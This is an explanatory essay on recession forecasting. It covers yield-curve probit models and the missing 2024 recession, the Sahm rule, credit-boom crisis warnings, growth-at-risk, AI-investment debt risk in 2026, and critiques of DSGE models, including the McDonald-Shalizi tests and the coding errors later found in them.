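In 1996, Estrella and Mishkin, in *The Yield Curve as a Predictor of U.S. Recessions*, turned the spread into a recession probability with a probit model:

probability of recession a year ahead = Φ(a + b × spread),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* (2026) uses the same method, with a = −0.5333 and b = −0.6330. In July 2026 the spread averaged 0.78 points, which gives

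Φ(−0.5333 − 0.6330 × 0.7822) = Φ(−1.028) = 15.2%

as the probability that the United States will be in recession in July 2027. With the same formula, a spread of zero gives 30%, a spread of −1 gives 54% and a spread of −2 gives 77%.

In an out-of-sample test starting in the early 1970s, Estrella and Mishkin compared the spread with share prices and two indexes of leading indicators. The leading indexes gave the best forecasts one quarter ahead, but the spread did best from two quarters onwards, and its advantage grew with the horizon. Six quarters ahead, the other three indicators gave almost the same probability of recession in every period, so they had no forecasting power.

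The spread gave strong warnings before the recessions of 1973–75, 1980 and 1981–82. But a year before the 1990–91 recession, it implied a probability of only 25%, so anyone waiting for a probability above 50% would have missed it. Estrella and Mishkin still regard 25% as a fairly strong warning, because the model usually gives less than 10% in normal times. They suggest that the signal was weaker because high interest rates played a smaller part in that recession.

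### A long record, mostly in one country

Before 2022, the yield curve had an impressive record of signalling US recessions. Estrella and Trubin noted in *The Yield Curve as a Leading Indicator* (2006) that short rates had risen above long rates before each of the previous six recessions. *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports that the ten-year rate has fallen below the one-year rate before every US recession since the 1950s, and has rarely done so without a recession following. The curve also inverted before the pandemic recession of 2020, but Chinn and Ferrara treat that as a coincidence.

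The Federal Reserve's *Unpredictable Recessions* (2021) reports that the spread has an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 at four quarters, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Removing the term premium lowered the area to 0.76. If the spread worked only because it reflects investors' interest rate expectations, removing the premium should have improved the forecasts. Either the premium also contains information about recessions, or economists cannot measure it well enough to remove it cleanly.

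The signal is also much better at separating recessions from normal times than at predicting growth. Econbrowser's *Structural Breaks in the Term Spread-GDP Growth Relationship* regresses US growth over the next year on the spread and the short rate, which together explain only about 4% of the variation in growth since 1984.

Outside the United States, the spread's record is mixed. Chinn and Ferrara tested it on data from 1995 onwards and found that it worked about as well in Canada as in the United States, about half as well in Germany and France, and essentially not at all in Britain. In Italy and Japan, a low spread went with a lower risk of recession, the opposite of what the theory implies. They suggest that fears about government debt distorted the Italian spread, and that interest rates stuck near zero distorted the Japanese one.

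Their alarm thresholds also vary. In the basic model, the threshold is 40% for the United States and Germany but 20% for Canada and France, because a higher one would have missed recessions there. Choosing the threshold after seeing the recessions makes any signal look better than it would have been if used at the time.

The probability is also imprecise. Liberty Street Economics reports that in April 2025 a model based on the spread gave a 51% chance of a US recession starting within a year. To see how much this depended on the particular history of the sample, the researchers reshuffled blocks of past data into 999 alternative histories and re-estimated the model on each. About two-thirds of the resulting probabilities lay between 39% and 64%. A second model, which also used recent changes in the short rate, gave a 75% chance, and no recession began in those 12 months.

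### The missing recession of 2024

The gap between two-year and ten-year US rates turned negative in July 2022 and reached −1.08 points a year later. By May 2024 this was already the longest inversion since the 1970s, according to MUFG's *Longest 2s 10s Yield Curve Inversion Since the 1970s* (2024). The gap between three-month and ten-year rates also turned negative in October 2022. Many analysts considered inversion a nearly infallible recession signal, according to Capital Spectator's *The Yield Curve’s “Infallible” Recession Signal Failed This Time*. It added to the widespread expectation of a recession in 2023, but none came that year or in 2024.

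Some analysts then treated the end of the inversion as the real warning, because in some earlier cycles the curve had returned to its normal slope shortly before a recession began. Economists at the bank BMO calculated that the return in September 2024 pointed to a recession starting between April and July 2025, though they noted that this signal had been right only half the time. No recession began in those months.

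The economist Menzie Chinn reviews the possible explanations in Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026), based on new work with Laurent Ferrara. One is chance. The New York Fed's formula gives a 66% probability of recession when the spread is −1.5 points, so about a third of such warnings should be false. The inversion lasted more than two years but counts as only one false alarm, which is weak evidence against the signal.

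The relation between the term spread and recessions may also have changed. *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024* (Chinn, 2026) estimated a model on data from 1960 to 2018, with a warning threshold of 33%. The model predicted every recession since 1960, leaving aside the pandemic, but also predicted one for 2024 that did not happen. When Chinn re-estimated it on all the data up to 2026, it still gave the false alarm but no longer predicted the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. One false alarm and one unusual recession could change the results this much because the data contain so few recessions.

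In other explanations, the basic model leaves something out. Chinn and Ferrara measured how much different additions improved the fit, on a scale where 0 means a model explains nothing. The basic model scored 0.26 on the full sample.

- *The term premium.* Adding an estimate of it made no appreciable difference.
- *Expected unemployment.* If investors expect unemployment to rise, they also expect the central bank to cut rates. Including this brought the 2024 probability below the 40% threshold, but the model then missed the recession of 2008–09 and fitted no better overall.
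- *Debt service.* This is the share of borrowers' income that goes on interest and repayments. Adding it raised the score to 0.57 and removed the false alarm, while the model still caught the recessions of 1990–91 and 2008–09.

The debt-service result makes economic sense, because a rise in interest rates should do more harm when borrowers already spend much of their income on debt payments. Hindsight is also less of a concern because Claudio Borio and two co-authors had proposed the ratio as a recession predictor in 2020, and a version that Chinn and Ferrara estimated only on pre-2020 data also did not predict a recession for 2024. But Chinn and Ferrara tried several additions to their model after the outcome was known, and with only three or four recessions in the sample, a slow-moving variable can fit them by luck.

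Evidence from other countries is mixed. In Germany, the inversion of December 2022 implied a 70% probability of recession. Adding debt service removes this warning too, according to Econbrowser's *What Did the German Term Spread Predict for 2024?* (2026). The warning may have been correct, though, because German output shrank in 2023–24. An IMF working paper calls this a pronounced recession, but neither the German Council of Economic Experts nor the institute whose dates Chinn uses has declared one. For Canada, Econbrowser's *The Canadian Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) reports that the model with debt service still predicted a 2024 recession that did not happen. The basic Canadian model gave the same false alarm and had missed the 2008 recession.

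Angry Bear's *Why has the inverted yield curve failed?* (2024) looks at bank lending. Banks borrow at short-term rates and lend at long-term ones, so an inversion usually makes them lend less. US banks did tighten their lending in 2022 and early 2023, but the pressure eased from the third quarter of 2023. The blog offers the recovery of supply chains after the pandemic as a possible reason. This explanation fits the timing, but it rests on comparing charts for one episode.

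The spread still has some predictive value despite the false alarm. *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions* (Coe and Vahey, 2025) scored forecasts up to the end of 2023, which includes much of the inversion, and found that both the spread and a measure of financial conditions still did relatively well at the longer horizons that the Survey of Professional Forecasters covers. *Monetary Policy, Inflation Outlook, and Recession Probabilities*, a 2022 article from the Chicago Fed, cites evidence that a spread based on investors' expectations of short-term rates six quarters ahead predicts recessions better than the usual ten-year spread. *Does Uncertainty Really Predict Recessions?* (Hathhorn, Jackson and Owyang, 2026) found that measures of economic uncertainty improve forecasts based on financial variables.

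### The Sahm rule and the leading index

The Sahm rule uses unemployment, which tends to rise quickly once a recession begins. It takes the average unemployment rate over the latest three months and subtracts the lowest such average of the previous twelve months:

indicator = latest three-month average − lowest three-month average of the past year.

The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months, for example after a rise from 3.6% to 4.1%. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed it in 2019 as a way to start payments to households early in a recession. The rule mainly detects recessions that have just begun, which is useful because the official announcement comes much later.

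The indicator crossed its threshold in the summer of 2024, when July's unemployment rate was reported at 4.3%, but no recession followed. Sahm had doubted the signal at the time because unemployment was rising partly as many people, including recent immigrants, started looking for work, without the wave of layoffs that normally drives it up in a recession. In December 2024, in Econbrowser's *A Contrarian View on Recession Probabilities*, Chinn also thought that no recession had started in July, though the data were still preliminary.

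The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes an index that combines ten leading indicators, including building permits, new claims for unemployment benefit, share prices and a term spread. The index fell for almost two years from early 2022. The Conference Board repeatedly forecast a recession based on this decline, then withdrew the warning in February 2024. This failure is related to the yield curve's because the index includes a term spread.

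Estrella and Mishkin found that the index had already given several false alarms during the expansion of 1982 to 1990, even in forecasts just one quarter ahead. They also warned that its compilers had often revised it afterwards to improve its performance. The current version can therefore appear to have predicted past recessions much better than the versions people used at the time.

### Credit booms before financial crises

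Other researchers look for the conditions that make a severe bust possible. In *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (2012), Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor assembled bank lending figures for 14 countries going back to 1870. They found that fast growth in lending over the previous five years made a financial crisis more likely. The effect was modest, with the probability of a crisis over the next five years rising by 2.8 percentage points when lending growth in one year was one standard deviation higher.

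Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, got almost the same result with data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They counted a crisis when bank shares fell by more than 30% amid widespread bank failures, or when short-term lenders pulled their money out of banks in a panic. By this definition, a crisis began in 4% of country-years.

They then asked whether the danger is concentrated in the largest booms, when borrowing and asset prices rise together. They put a country in the business "red zone" if its three-year growth in business debt was in the top fifth of the sample and its growth in share prices in the top third. Business debt had to rise by about 9% of GDP and share prices by about 30% after inflation. For the household red zone, household debt had to rise by 7.6% of GDP and house prices by about 13.5%.

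| Warning signal | Business | Household | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country-years in the red zone | 75 | 114 | 170 | 19 |
| Followed by a crisis within three years | 34 | 42 | 61 | 15 |
| False alarms | 41 | 72 | 109 | 4 |
| Share followed by a crisis (%) | 45 | 37 | 36 | 79 |
| Crises with a warning in the three years before | 20 | 21 | 32 | 7 |
| Crises missed | 30 | 23 | 18 | 37 |

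Greenwood and colleagues put the risk of a crisis in the red zone at about 40% (45% for business and 37% for households), compared with about 7% in normal times. A government that watched both zones would have been warned of 32 of the 50 crises, but almost two-thirds of its warning years would have been false alarms.

Some of these false alarms were early warnings. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. The warnings of 2002 and 2003 count as false because the crisis began more than three years later. A single boom can also keep a country in the red zone for several years, so the 170 country-years contain far fewer separate episodes.

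Greenwood and colleagues set their thresholds using the whole sample, including data that forecasters would not have had at the time. When they recalculated the thresholds each year using only earlier data, the extra risk of a crisis within three years fell from 38 to 34 percentage points for business and from 30 to 24 for households. Ending the analysis in 2000 barely changed the business result and strengthened the household one, so the link does not depend on the 2008 crisis and could have been found before it.

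A "yellow zone" with lower limits on debt and price growth would have signaled 41 of the 50 crises, but only 103 of the 515 country-years in the zone were followed by a crisis. Seven of the nine crises it missed came soon after an earlier crisis, when credit and asset prices had not yet recovered.

Whether to act on a warning depends on what a false alarm costs. Greenwood and colleagues put the total cost of a crisis at about 150% of a year's GDP, because output often never returns to its earlier path. Suppose preventive measures, such as making banks hold more capital, would avoid a tenth of that cost, or 15% of GDP. With a 36% chance of a crisis, the expected saving is 5.4% of GDP. The chance of a false alarm is then 64%, so the measures are worthwhile if they cost less than 8.4% of GDP when no crisis was coming. The tenth is only an illustration, since Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge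 that nobody has rigorous estimates of how much such measures achieve.

### Growth-at-risk

Another approach forecasts how bad growth could plausibly get. In *Vulnerable Growth* (2019), Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone estimated the 5th percentile of future US growth, the rate that growth should fall below only one time in twenty. Economists often call this figure growth-at-risk.

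An ordinary regression predicts the average. To predict a percentile, a quantile regression penalises errors in the two directions differently. For the 5th percentile, the penalty is

- 0.05 × (outcome − forecast) if growth is higher than the forecast
- 0.95 × (forecast − outcome) if growth is lower.

The penalty for being too optimistic is 19 times the penalty for being too pessimistic, so the line with the smallest total penalty is low enough that only about 5% of outcomes fall below it.

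Adrian and colleagues predicted the distribution of future GDP growth from current growth and an index of financial conditions, which combines measures such as borrowing costs and market volatility. When financial conditions worsened, the 5th percentile of predicted growth dropped sharply while the upper percentiles hardly moved. A central forecast would not show most of this change in risk.

Mikkel Plagborg-Møller and three co-authors disputed the result in *When Is Growth at Risk?* (2020). The 5th percentile can fall because expected average growth is lower or because the possible outcomes are more spread out. If growth follows a bell curve with an average of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the 5th percentile is −1.3%. It falls to −2.3% if the average drops to 1%, or to −2.9% if the standard deviation rises to 3 points instead. Growth-at-risk adds to a forecast of average growth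 only if economists can detect changes in the spread from the data.

Plagborg-Møller and colleagues found no predictor that gave reliable advance warning of any feature of the distribution of GDP growth other than its average, and financial data added little even to forecasts of the average. This is hard to overcome because forty years of quarterly figures contain only eight quarters in the worst 5%, and these come from a handful of recessions. In Chinn and Ferrara's tests, a financial conditions index helped to predict recessions in the United States and Canada, but it had no significant effect in Britain, France or Japan and the wrong sign in Germany and Sweden.

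The objection applies less to credit booms, because debt builds up over years, while financial conditions change from week to week and tend to worsen once trouble has started. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues were also studying growth over the following quarters, not the risk of a banking crisis within three years.

### Fragility and timing

Warning signals are better at identifying fragile economies than at predicting when a crisis will start. After a country enters the business red zone, the probability of a crisis is 13% within one year, 27% within two and 45% within three. A policymaker therefore has good reason to worry about the next three years, but would be wrong 87% of the time to predict a crisis within one year. In the sample, output never fell by 2% or more in the year after a country was in the business red zone, but it did within four years in 40% of cases.

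A credit boom can therefore be a valuable warning without improving a growth forecast. Greenwood and colleagues' estimate of the chance of a crisis within three years also takes account of how many other countries are in the red zone. For the United States, it was already 31% in 2002 and rose to 51% by 2006. A forecaster who responded in 2002 by predicting a recession for 2003, and repeated the prediction each year, would have been wrong for five years running.

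A boom may also end without a crisis. After the false alarms, growth over the next three years was close to normal. This is partly by definition, since false alarms exclude cases that ended in a crisis, but it shows that a slump does not always follow rapid borrowing. Greenwood and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as support for Charles Kindleberger and Hyman Minsky, who argued that optimism in a boom leads to the excessive borrowing that later causes the bust. Models that generate such cycles internally try to explain this process, but the red zone does not indicate what will set off a crisis.

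The yield curve comes closer to a timing signal because it responds to what the central bank and investors are doing now. If the debt-service result holds up, the two kinds of evidence complement each other, because rising interest rates may bring on a recession mainly when borrowers are already fragile. That would explain why a recession followed the same yield-curve signal in 2007 but not in 2024.

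### The debate over AI spending in 2026

Economists disagreed in late 2026 about the risks from AI investment, mostly about how fragile the economy was. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics expected strong US growth in 2027, above the consensus of 2.2%, but thought the next recession would be deep. Pringle reports that Pearce pointed to the debt behind AI spending, weaker hiring by small firms and a government with less room to borrow than in earlier downturns. Goldman Sachs, which forecast growth of 2.7%, estimated that companies had issued $500 billion of AI-related debt so far in 2026 and would issue another $420 billion in 2027.

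In the survey where macroeconomists named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession, few expected a recession soon. Chinn's account of the survey in Econbrowser describes how the risks are connected. The largest data-centre companies plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia alone accounts for about $700 billion in commitments between companies, some of it "circular", meaning that suppliers help finance their own customers. Technology companies make up a third to a half of the value of the S&P 500 share index. A loss of confidence could therefore reduce share prices, credit and investment at the same time.

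US GDP is a little over $30 trillion a year, and Goldman's two figures add up to about 3% of it. The business red zone requires total business debt to rise by about 9% of GDP over three years and share prices to rise steeply. AI borrowing at this rate would not be enough by itself, but all other business borrowing also counts towards the total. This rough comparison leaves out spending that companies finance from profits or by selling shares.

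The red zone is meant to predict only banking crises, but a bust could do harm without one. Pearce cited the end of the dot-com boom in 2001. The fall in GDP was one of the mildest on record, but the economy kept losing jobs until the summer of 2003.

The timing signals showed no unusual risk of recession. *Why the Treasury yield curve is important* (Phillips, 2026) reported that investors were again watching the yield curve closely by September 2026, but the New York Fed's model put the probability of recession in October 2027 at only 12.4%, close to the average for all periods. The Sahm indicator stood at 0.00 in September and October. Neither measure accounts for how much AI companies owe or whether their investments will pay off, so both could stay low until a bust had begun.

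## What the models assume, and tests on simulated economies

A credit boom raises the risk of a crisis, but a standard DSGE model makes much the same forecast whether or not there is a boom, because of its assumptions. Economists have argued about these assumptions for decades. Some have also tested such models on simulated data, where the right answer is known.

### Why the forecast returns to normal

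The smallest DSGE model in common use has three equations, which Safar (2026), in *DSGE and Agent-Based Models in Monetary Policy Analysis*, sets out. If the central bank adjusts its interest rate at once and not gradually, they are

- output gap = expected output gap − sensitivity × (interest rate − expected inflation − natural rate)
- inflation = 0.99 × expected inflation + slope × output gap
- interest rate = response to inflation × inflation + response to output × output gap.

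The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds potential, and the other variables are deviations from their normal levels. The natural rate is the interest rate, after inflation, that would keep output at potential. A burst of demand raises the natural rate.

Suppose that 80% of a demand shock survives from each quarter to the next, and that the slope is 0.1. People in the model know this, so they expect inflation next quarter to be 0.8 times today's deviation. Putting that into the second equation gives

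output gap = (1 − 0.99 × 0.8) ÷ 0.1 × inflation = 2.08 × inflation.

If annual inflation is 5% and the target is 2%, inflation exceeds the target by 0.75 points a quarter and output is about 1.6% above potential.

| Quarters ahead | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, annual rate (%) | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Output above potential (%) | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The speed of the return depends only on the assumption that the shock fades by a fifth each quarter. A tougher central bank would reduce the initial effect without changing that speed.

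Larger models work in the same way. Once solved, they have the form

deviations next quarter = T × deviations this quarter + effect of new shocks,

where T is a table of coefficients. To forecast several quarters ahead, the computer multiplies by T repeatedly and sets new shocks to zero. Modellers keep only solutions in which the economy eventually settles down, so the multiplication shrinks every deviation towards zero. As in an autoregression with several past values, inflation may first rise for a few quarters, but an economy that starts at its normal position stays there.

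The uncertainty around the forecast does not depend on the state of the economy either. If shocks always have the same typical size, the range of outcomes a year ahead is equally wide in a calm year and at the height of a boom. Such a model therefore cannot produce the rising crisis risk that Greenwood and colleagues found after credit booms.

### What each assumption does to a forecast

*On DSGE Models* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt, 2018) describes the main models used before the 2008 crisis, which had a single household that represented all households and could borrow whenever it wanted. Such a household spreads a one-off government payment over many years, so its spending hardly changes. Many real households cannot borrow, and they spend much of the money at once, so a forecaster who relied on these models would tend to underestimate the boost from such payments. A newer model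 by Greg Kaplan and two co-authors has many types of household. In that model, an interest rate cut at first affects only a few of them, and most of its effect comes later, as their spending raises other people's incomes.

Rational expectations means that people in the model make the same forecasts as the model itself. If the model's central bank always brings inflation back to target, people keep expecting it to, so the model may understate the chance of a long surge in inflation. In standard models, the assumption also gives implausibly large immediate effects to a central bank's promise to keep interest rates low for longer. Economists call this the forward guidance puzzle.

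Straight-line equations keep effects proportional to shocks, so booms and slumps are mirror images. Christiano and colleagues say that this approximation is very accurate for shocks of the size the United States saw after the Second World War, and that computers could not handle large non-linear models before the crisis. The approximation fails when the economy hits a limit, such as when interest rates are stuck at zero. Extra government spending usually raises output by less than the amount spent in these models, because the central bank responds by raising interest rates. When rates are stuck at zero, it can raise output by much more than the amount spent. A forecaster who ignored the limit would misjudge both the slump and the effect of the government's response.

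The way these models usually treat prices has a similar weakness. They assume that each firm has a fixed chance of being able to change its price in any quarter, however fast costs are rising. In the version that Christiano and colleagues estimated, firms change prices every 2.3 quarters on average. They accept that this assumption makes sense only when inflation is moderate. In a surge, firms are likely to change prices more often, so firms in the model would pass on higher costs too slowly. The Bank of England found the same fault in its own assumptions after 2022.

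Modellers usually draw the shocks from a bell curve. A quarterly shock four standard deviations below the average should then occur about once in 8,000 years, so a collapse is practically impossible in the model. Because the shocks come from outside the modelled economy, nothing that happens in a boom makes a bad shock more likely.

Safar's simulation illustrates how much such assumptions can matter. A one-point rise in interest rates reduced output by at most 3.0% in a three-equation DSGE model and by 4.8% in a simple agent-based model, where the slump also lasted longer. But Safar chose the parameters of both models, so the difference does not show which is closer to reality.

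### Why banks were missing

Christiano and colleagues explain that modellers paid little attention to banks because recessions in the United States and western Europe between the Second World War and 2008 had not seemed closely tied to finance. The share price crash of 1987 and the end of the technology boom in 2001 had only minor effects on the whole economy. Economists had also built models in which lenders restrict credit, but these responded to shocks in much the same way as models without such limits.

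A later model by Mark Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki adds shadow banks, which are lenders without deposit insurance or a promise of help from the central bank. They buy long-term assets with short-term loans that they must keep renewing. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the model with a shadow bank that has assets of 120 and debts of 100. Even a forced sale of its assets would raise enough to repay its lenders, so they have no reason to panic. Then a fall in house prices reduces the assets to 110. The bank can still pay its debts in normal conditions, but a forced sale would now raise only 95. A lender who expects the others to withdraw should therefore withdraw too, and the bank fails.

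A loss of 10 has made a collapse possible but not certain. No straight-line equation can reproduce this, because the same loss would have done little harm to a bank with more assets. The model might help to estimate the probability of a crisis. Christiano and colleagues think it has an advantage over purely statistical methods because it can also use data from the many years without a crisis. That advantage depends on the theory being right about behaviour in a panic. They call such models "still in their infancy" and doubt the assumption that people know the odds of an event that happens two or three times a century.

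### The critics and the defence

Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel Prize, criticised DSGE models in a working paper called *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*. His main complaint is about identification, the problem of working out causes from data. Data can show that prices and output both rose, but a modeller needs further assumptions to say why. According to a summary by Niepelt, Romer argues that DSGE modellers supply these assumptions through fixed parameter values, convenient probability distributions and strong priors. Economists in the 1970s attacked the large models of their day for assumptions that were not credible, and Romer thinks the newer ones are "no more credible and far more opaque". In *Trouble with Macroeconomics, Update*, he defends naming Smets and Wouters, arguing that scientists should put their reputations behind their claims.

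Research on the causes of US business cycles gives Romer's complaint some support. Alejandro Justiniano and two co-authors attributed about half of the cyclical variation in output to changes in how efficiently the economy turns spending into new capital. Christiano and two co-authors then added financial data, including share prices, to a similar model. Their model attributed 13% of the variation to that cause and 60% to changes in how risky individual firms are. Defenders can fairly call this progress, because the earlier explanation implied that share prices rise in recessions, which they generally do not. But the earlier data had not been enough to identify the main cause. Neither result helps forecasters much, because both models treat the main cause as a shock from outside the model.

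Joseph Stiglitz, another Nobel laureate, focuses on crises. He says a model must explain how "even a moderate shock has large macroeconomic consequences", in a passage quoted by Christiano and colleagues. A model built for small shocks around a steady state can hardly do this. Stiglitz also objects to models with a single household and to models in which everyone faces the central bank's interest rate, because the rate that matters to a struggling firm is the one its bank charges.

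Christiano and colleagues reply that DSGE models with credit limits date from the 1990s, that some models before the crisis included households that could not borrow, and that in the shadow-bank model a moderate loss causes a collapse. These examples refute the claim that DSGE models cannot contain such features, but they are a weaker defense of the models that central banks used for forecasting, which mostly lacked them. Christiano and colleagues concede that the models did not show the growing danger before 2008, and point out that most regulators, bankers and other economists missed it too.

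Their best argument for DSGE models is that these models help evaluate new policies. A government cannot run experiments on the whole economy, and no past episode exactly matches the present. A purely statistical model does not reveal which of its coefficients would change under a new policy. A DSGE model's assumptions are explicit, so critics can find the weak ones and replace them. Christiano and colleagues admit that many different DSGE models fit the economy-wide data equally well, but believe that evidence on individual households and firms can show which is right.

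None of this requires accurate forecasts, and they doubt that future DSGE models will predict the time or nature of the next crisis. They also say the models pass a market test because central banks keep using them, but that shows only that policymakers find them helpful. If economists can extend a kind of model after every failure, it will always seem to have been repaired. Edge and Gürkaynak proposed a stricter test, whether the next generation of models can explain the first business cycle after they are built, even if they do not forecast it.

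### Recovering a model from its own data

The statisticians McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, left the economic argument aside and asked whether anyone could estimate such a model accurately even if it were true. They first fitted the Smets-Wouters model to US data and treated the resulting parameters as the truth. They then took the following steps:

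1. Simulate 3,100 quarters of data from the model and discard the first 1,000, so that the starting point does not matter.
2. Estimate the parameters from the first 25 years of the remaining data, and forecast the next 1,000 quarters.
3. Add five years of data and repeat, until the estimates use 275 years.
4. Run the whole exercise 100 times.

To make the task easier, they started every search for the best parameters at the true values. The simulated economy also had no structural breaks, though any real economy would have some over 275 years.

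McDonald and Shalizi found that many parameters stayed badly estimated. The estimate of how hours worked respond to wages was consistently about 93% too low, and the data contained almost no information about the parameter linking wages to past inflation. The average error in the parameters fell at first and then stopped falling. They concluded that accurate estimates would take thousands of years of data, and that the model would forecast poorly even if it were entirely correct.

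Their results do not fully support the second conclusion. Forecast errors fell markedly over the first 100 years of data, then levelled off only slightly above those of a forecaster who knew the true parameters. Nobody using the same data could do better than that forecaster on average. Better estimates would therefore have removed little of the remaining error, most of which came from future shocks. But economists have only about 60 years of US data, and errors in the simulation were still falling after 60 years, so estimation still matters in practice.

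A model with the wrong parameters can still forecast nearly as well as possible, because different combinations of parameters imply almost the same movements in the data. This is Romer's identification problem, and it affects policy advice more than forecasts, because two sets of parameters may imply the same inflation under the present policy but different inflation under a new one.

With the Lucas critique in mind, McDonald and Shalizi also asked whether the parameters for households and firms change when policy does. Across the simulations, errors in the estimates of some of these parameters were correlated with errors in the estimates of the central bank's rule, at up to 0.43. But the true values never changed, so the correlations show only that the estimation did not fully separate one influence from another.

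### Real data under the wrong labels

For their other test, McDonald and Shalizi gave the model real US data under false names. Hours worked might go in as inflation, and investment as hours worked. Shalizi (2022) explains the reasoning in *Your Favorite DSGE Sucks*. Relabelling makes no difference to an ordinary VAR, because the same coefficients appear in different places. But in a model with real economic content, each variable has its own role, so false labels should make it fit badly, just as a model of lynxes hunting hares should fail if someone swaps the animals.

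McDonald and Shalizi estimated the model on each of the 5,040 possible arrangements of the seven series, only one of which is correct. They used 200 quarters of data, up to early 2006, for each estimate and tested it on the 51 quarters to the end of 2018.

| Measure | Wrong orderings that did better than the true one |
|---|---|
| Squared forecast error, average percentage change across the series (main measure) | 38% |
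| Squared forecast error relative to each series' variance | 51% |
| Probability that the model gave to the test data | 8% |
| Fit to the estimation data, counting the priors | 0% |

They saw this as a strong reason to doubt that the model captures anything important about the economy. The ordering that gave the test data the highest probability put wages in place of output, output in place of inflation, inflation in place of consumption and consumption in place of wages.

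If the labels didn't matter, the true ordering would land at a random place in the ranking. The results on the first two measures look close to that. On the third, the true ordering did better than 92% of the others, which would happen by chance about one time in twelve. On the last measure it beat all of them, so the labels clearly affected the fit. But that measure uses data the model was fitted to, and it includes priors that economists had chosen for the correct labels. For instance, the prior for average inflation was centred on 0.62% a quarter, a sensible value for inflation but not for investment growth. Even so, 19% of the wrong orderings scored within 10% of the true one.

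The test period also matters because it included the financial crisis and a slow recovery, while the correctly labelled model kept predicting a much stronger recovery. It also predicted steady real wage growth of about 0.5% a quarter, which did not happen. Its average squared error for output was 2.32, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 for three of the best wrong orderings. For inflation, its error was 0.06, and those three did no better. The wrong labels helped mainly with output, spending and hours, where a model that predicted less growth for whatever reason would also have been more accurate. As the comparison with Federal Reserve forecasts showed, an uninformative forecast can have smaller errors simply because it stays closer to the average.

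One test period cannot show whether the model with the true labels would usually forecast worse than the scrambled versions. Still, so many nonsensical versions forecast as well as the real one that the result casts doubt on the claim that the model captures the economy's structure. If the model's accuracy came from its theory, scrambling the labels should have reduced its accuracy more.

### The coding errors

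The findings spread quickly. Marginal Revolution's *A Big and Embarrassing Challenge to DSGE Models* (2022) treated the swapping result as even worse for the model than the simulation results. Modellers were more sceptical. A forum for users of Dynare, a program for solving DSGE models, has a thread named after the paper, *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*. One reply there says that similar simulations by Stephanie Schmitt-Grohé and Martín Uribe had worked well. Another notes that economists already knew some parameters were hard to estimate and fixed their values in advance.

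Josh Brault, whose analysis himaginary (2022) reproduces, then checked the code and found two mistakes. When simulating data, the code multiplied each shock by its standard deviation twice. This shrank a shock with a standard deviation of 0.44 to 44% of its intended size, and one with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 15%. The simulated economy therefore fluctuated much too little, and the relative sizes of its shocks were wrong. Brault points out that the supposedly poor estimates of the shocks' sizes were close to the squares of the true values, so the procedure had correctly measured the faulty data.

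This error would also help explain why the estimated models seemed to fit the simulated data better than is theoretically possible in the long run. McDonald and Shalizi took this as a sign that even 275 years of data were too few, but data calmer than intended could also make the fit look too good.

The other mistake gave the same value to two unrelated parameters, firms' fixed costs and the central bank's response to inflation. This mistake is in the model's solution, so it could also have affected the swapping test. The correctly labelled model's typical error for output growth was about 1.5 points a quarter, which is large enough to make it an easy benchmark to beat. The published figures are not enough to tell how much of that error came from the mistake.

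In December 2022 Shalizi acknowledged that bugs affected all the numerical results and that the paper needed redoing. Shalizi's post still gave no corrected figures in July 2026, so the percentages in the table are not reliable evidence against the Smets-Wouters model. Shalizi remains confident in the general pattern, because the older Kydland-Prescott model had behaved the same way with standard software, but adds that readers may reasonably be less confident. Both tests are still worth running on any model, and for the simulation test that includes VARs and agent-based models.

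### Booms that cause busts

Correcting the code would not change the assumption that recessions come from outside shocks. Economists in an older tradition, including Michał Kalecki, Nicholas Kaldor, John Hicks and Richard Goodwin, argued that booms and busts produce each other. In Hyman Minsky's version, a long period of calm leads to the bust. At first, most borrowers can pay interest and repay their loans out of income. As years pass without a crisis, lenders accept people who can pay only the interest and must keep renewing their loans. Eventually they lend to people who cannot even pay the interest and rely on selling what they bought for more than they paid. If interest rates then rise slightly, or asset prices just stop rising, some of these borrowers have to sell. Prices fall, lenders become cautious, and people who had counted on renewing their loans must sell as well.

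Beaudry, Galizia and Portier (2020), in *Putting the Cycle Back into Business Cycle Analysis*, present evidence that internal forces of this general kind drive the US business cycle. Their mechanism, which they describe in *Reviving the Limit Cycle View of Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2015), depends on people's purchases rather than lenders' carelessness. When others are buying, unemployment is low and taking on debt feels safe, so people buy too. After some years they have all the houses, cars and equipment they want and cut back. Unemployment rises and debt feels riskier, so others cut back too. The slump lasts until enough of these goods have worn out.

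The result can be a limit cycle, a repeating path that the economy returns to whether it starts closer to the average or further away. A simple equation for the size of the swings shows how this works:

size next quarter = size × (1.1 − 0.1 × size²).

A small swing of 0.2 grows to 0.22 in the next quarter, while a large one of 2 shrinks to 1.4. Both approach 1 and stay there, so the swings neither die out nor grow without limit. A linear model cannot produce this pattern, because it multiplies small and large swings by the same factor.

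Simple autoregressions for employment and similar variables are weaker evidence of a stable economy than they seem. They imply that deviations fade, which is why economists usually believe the economy is stable, as Beaudry and colleagues acknowledge. But a straight line fitted to swings that stay within limits will nearly always imply this, even if the economy never settles.

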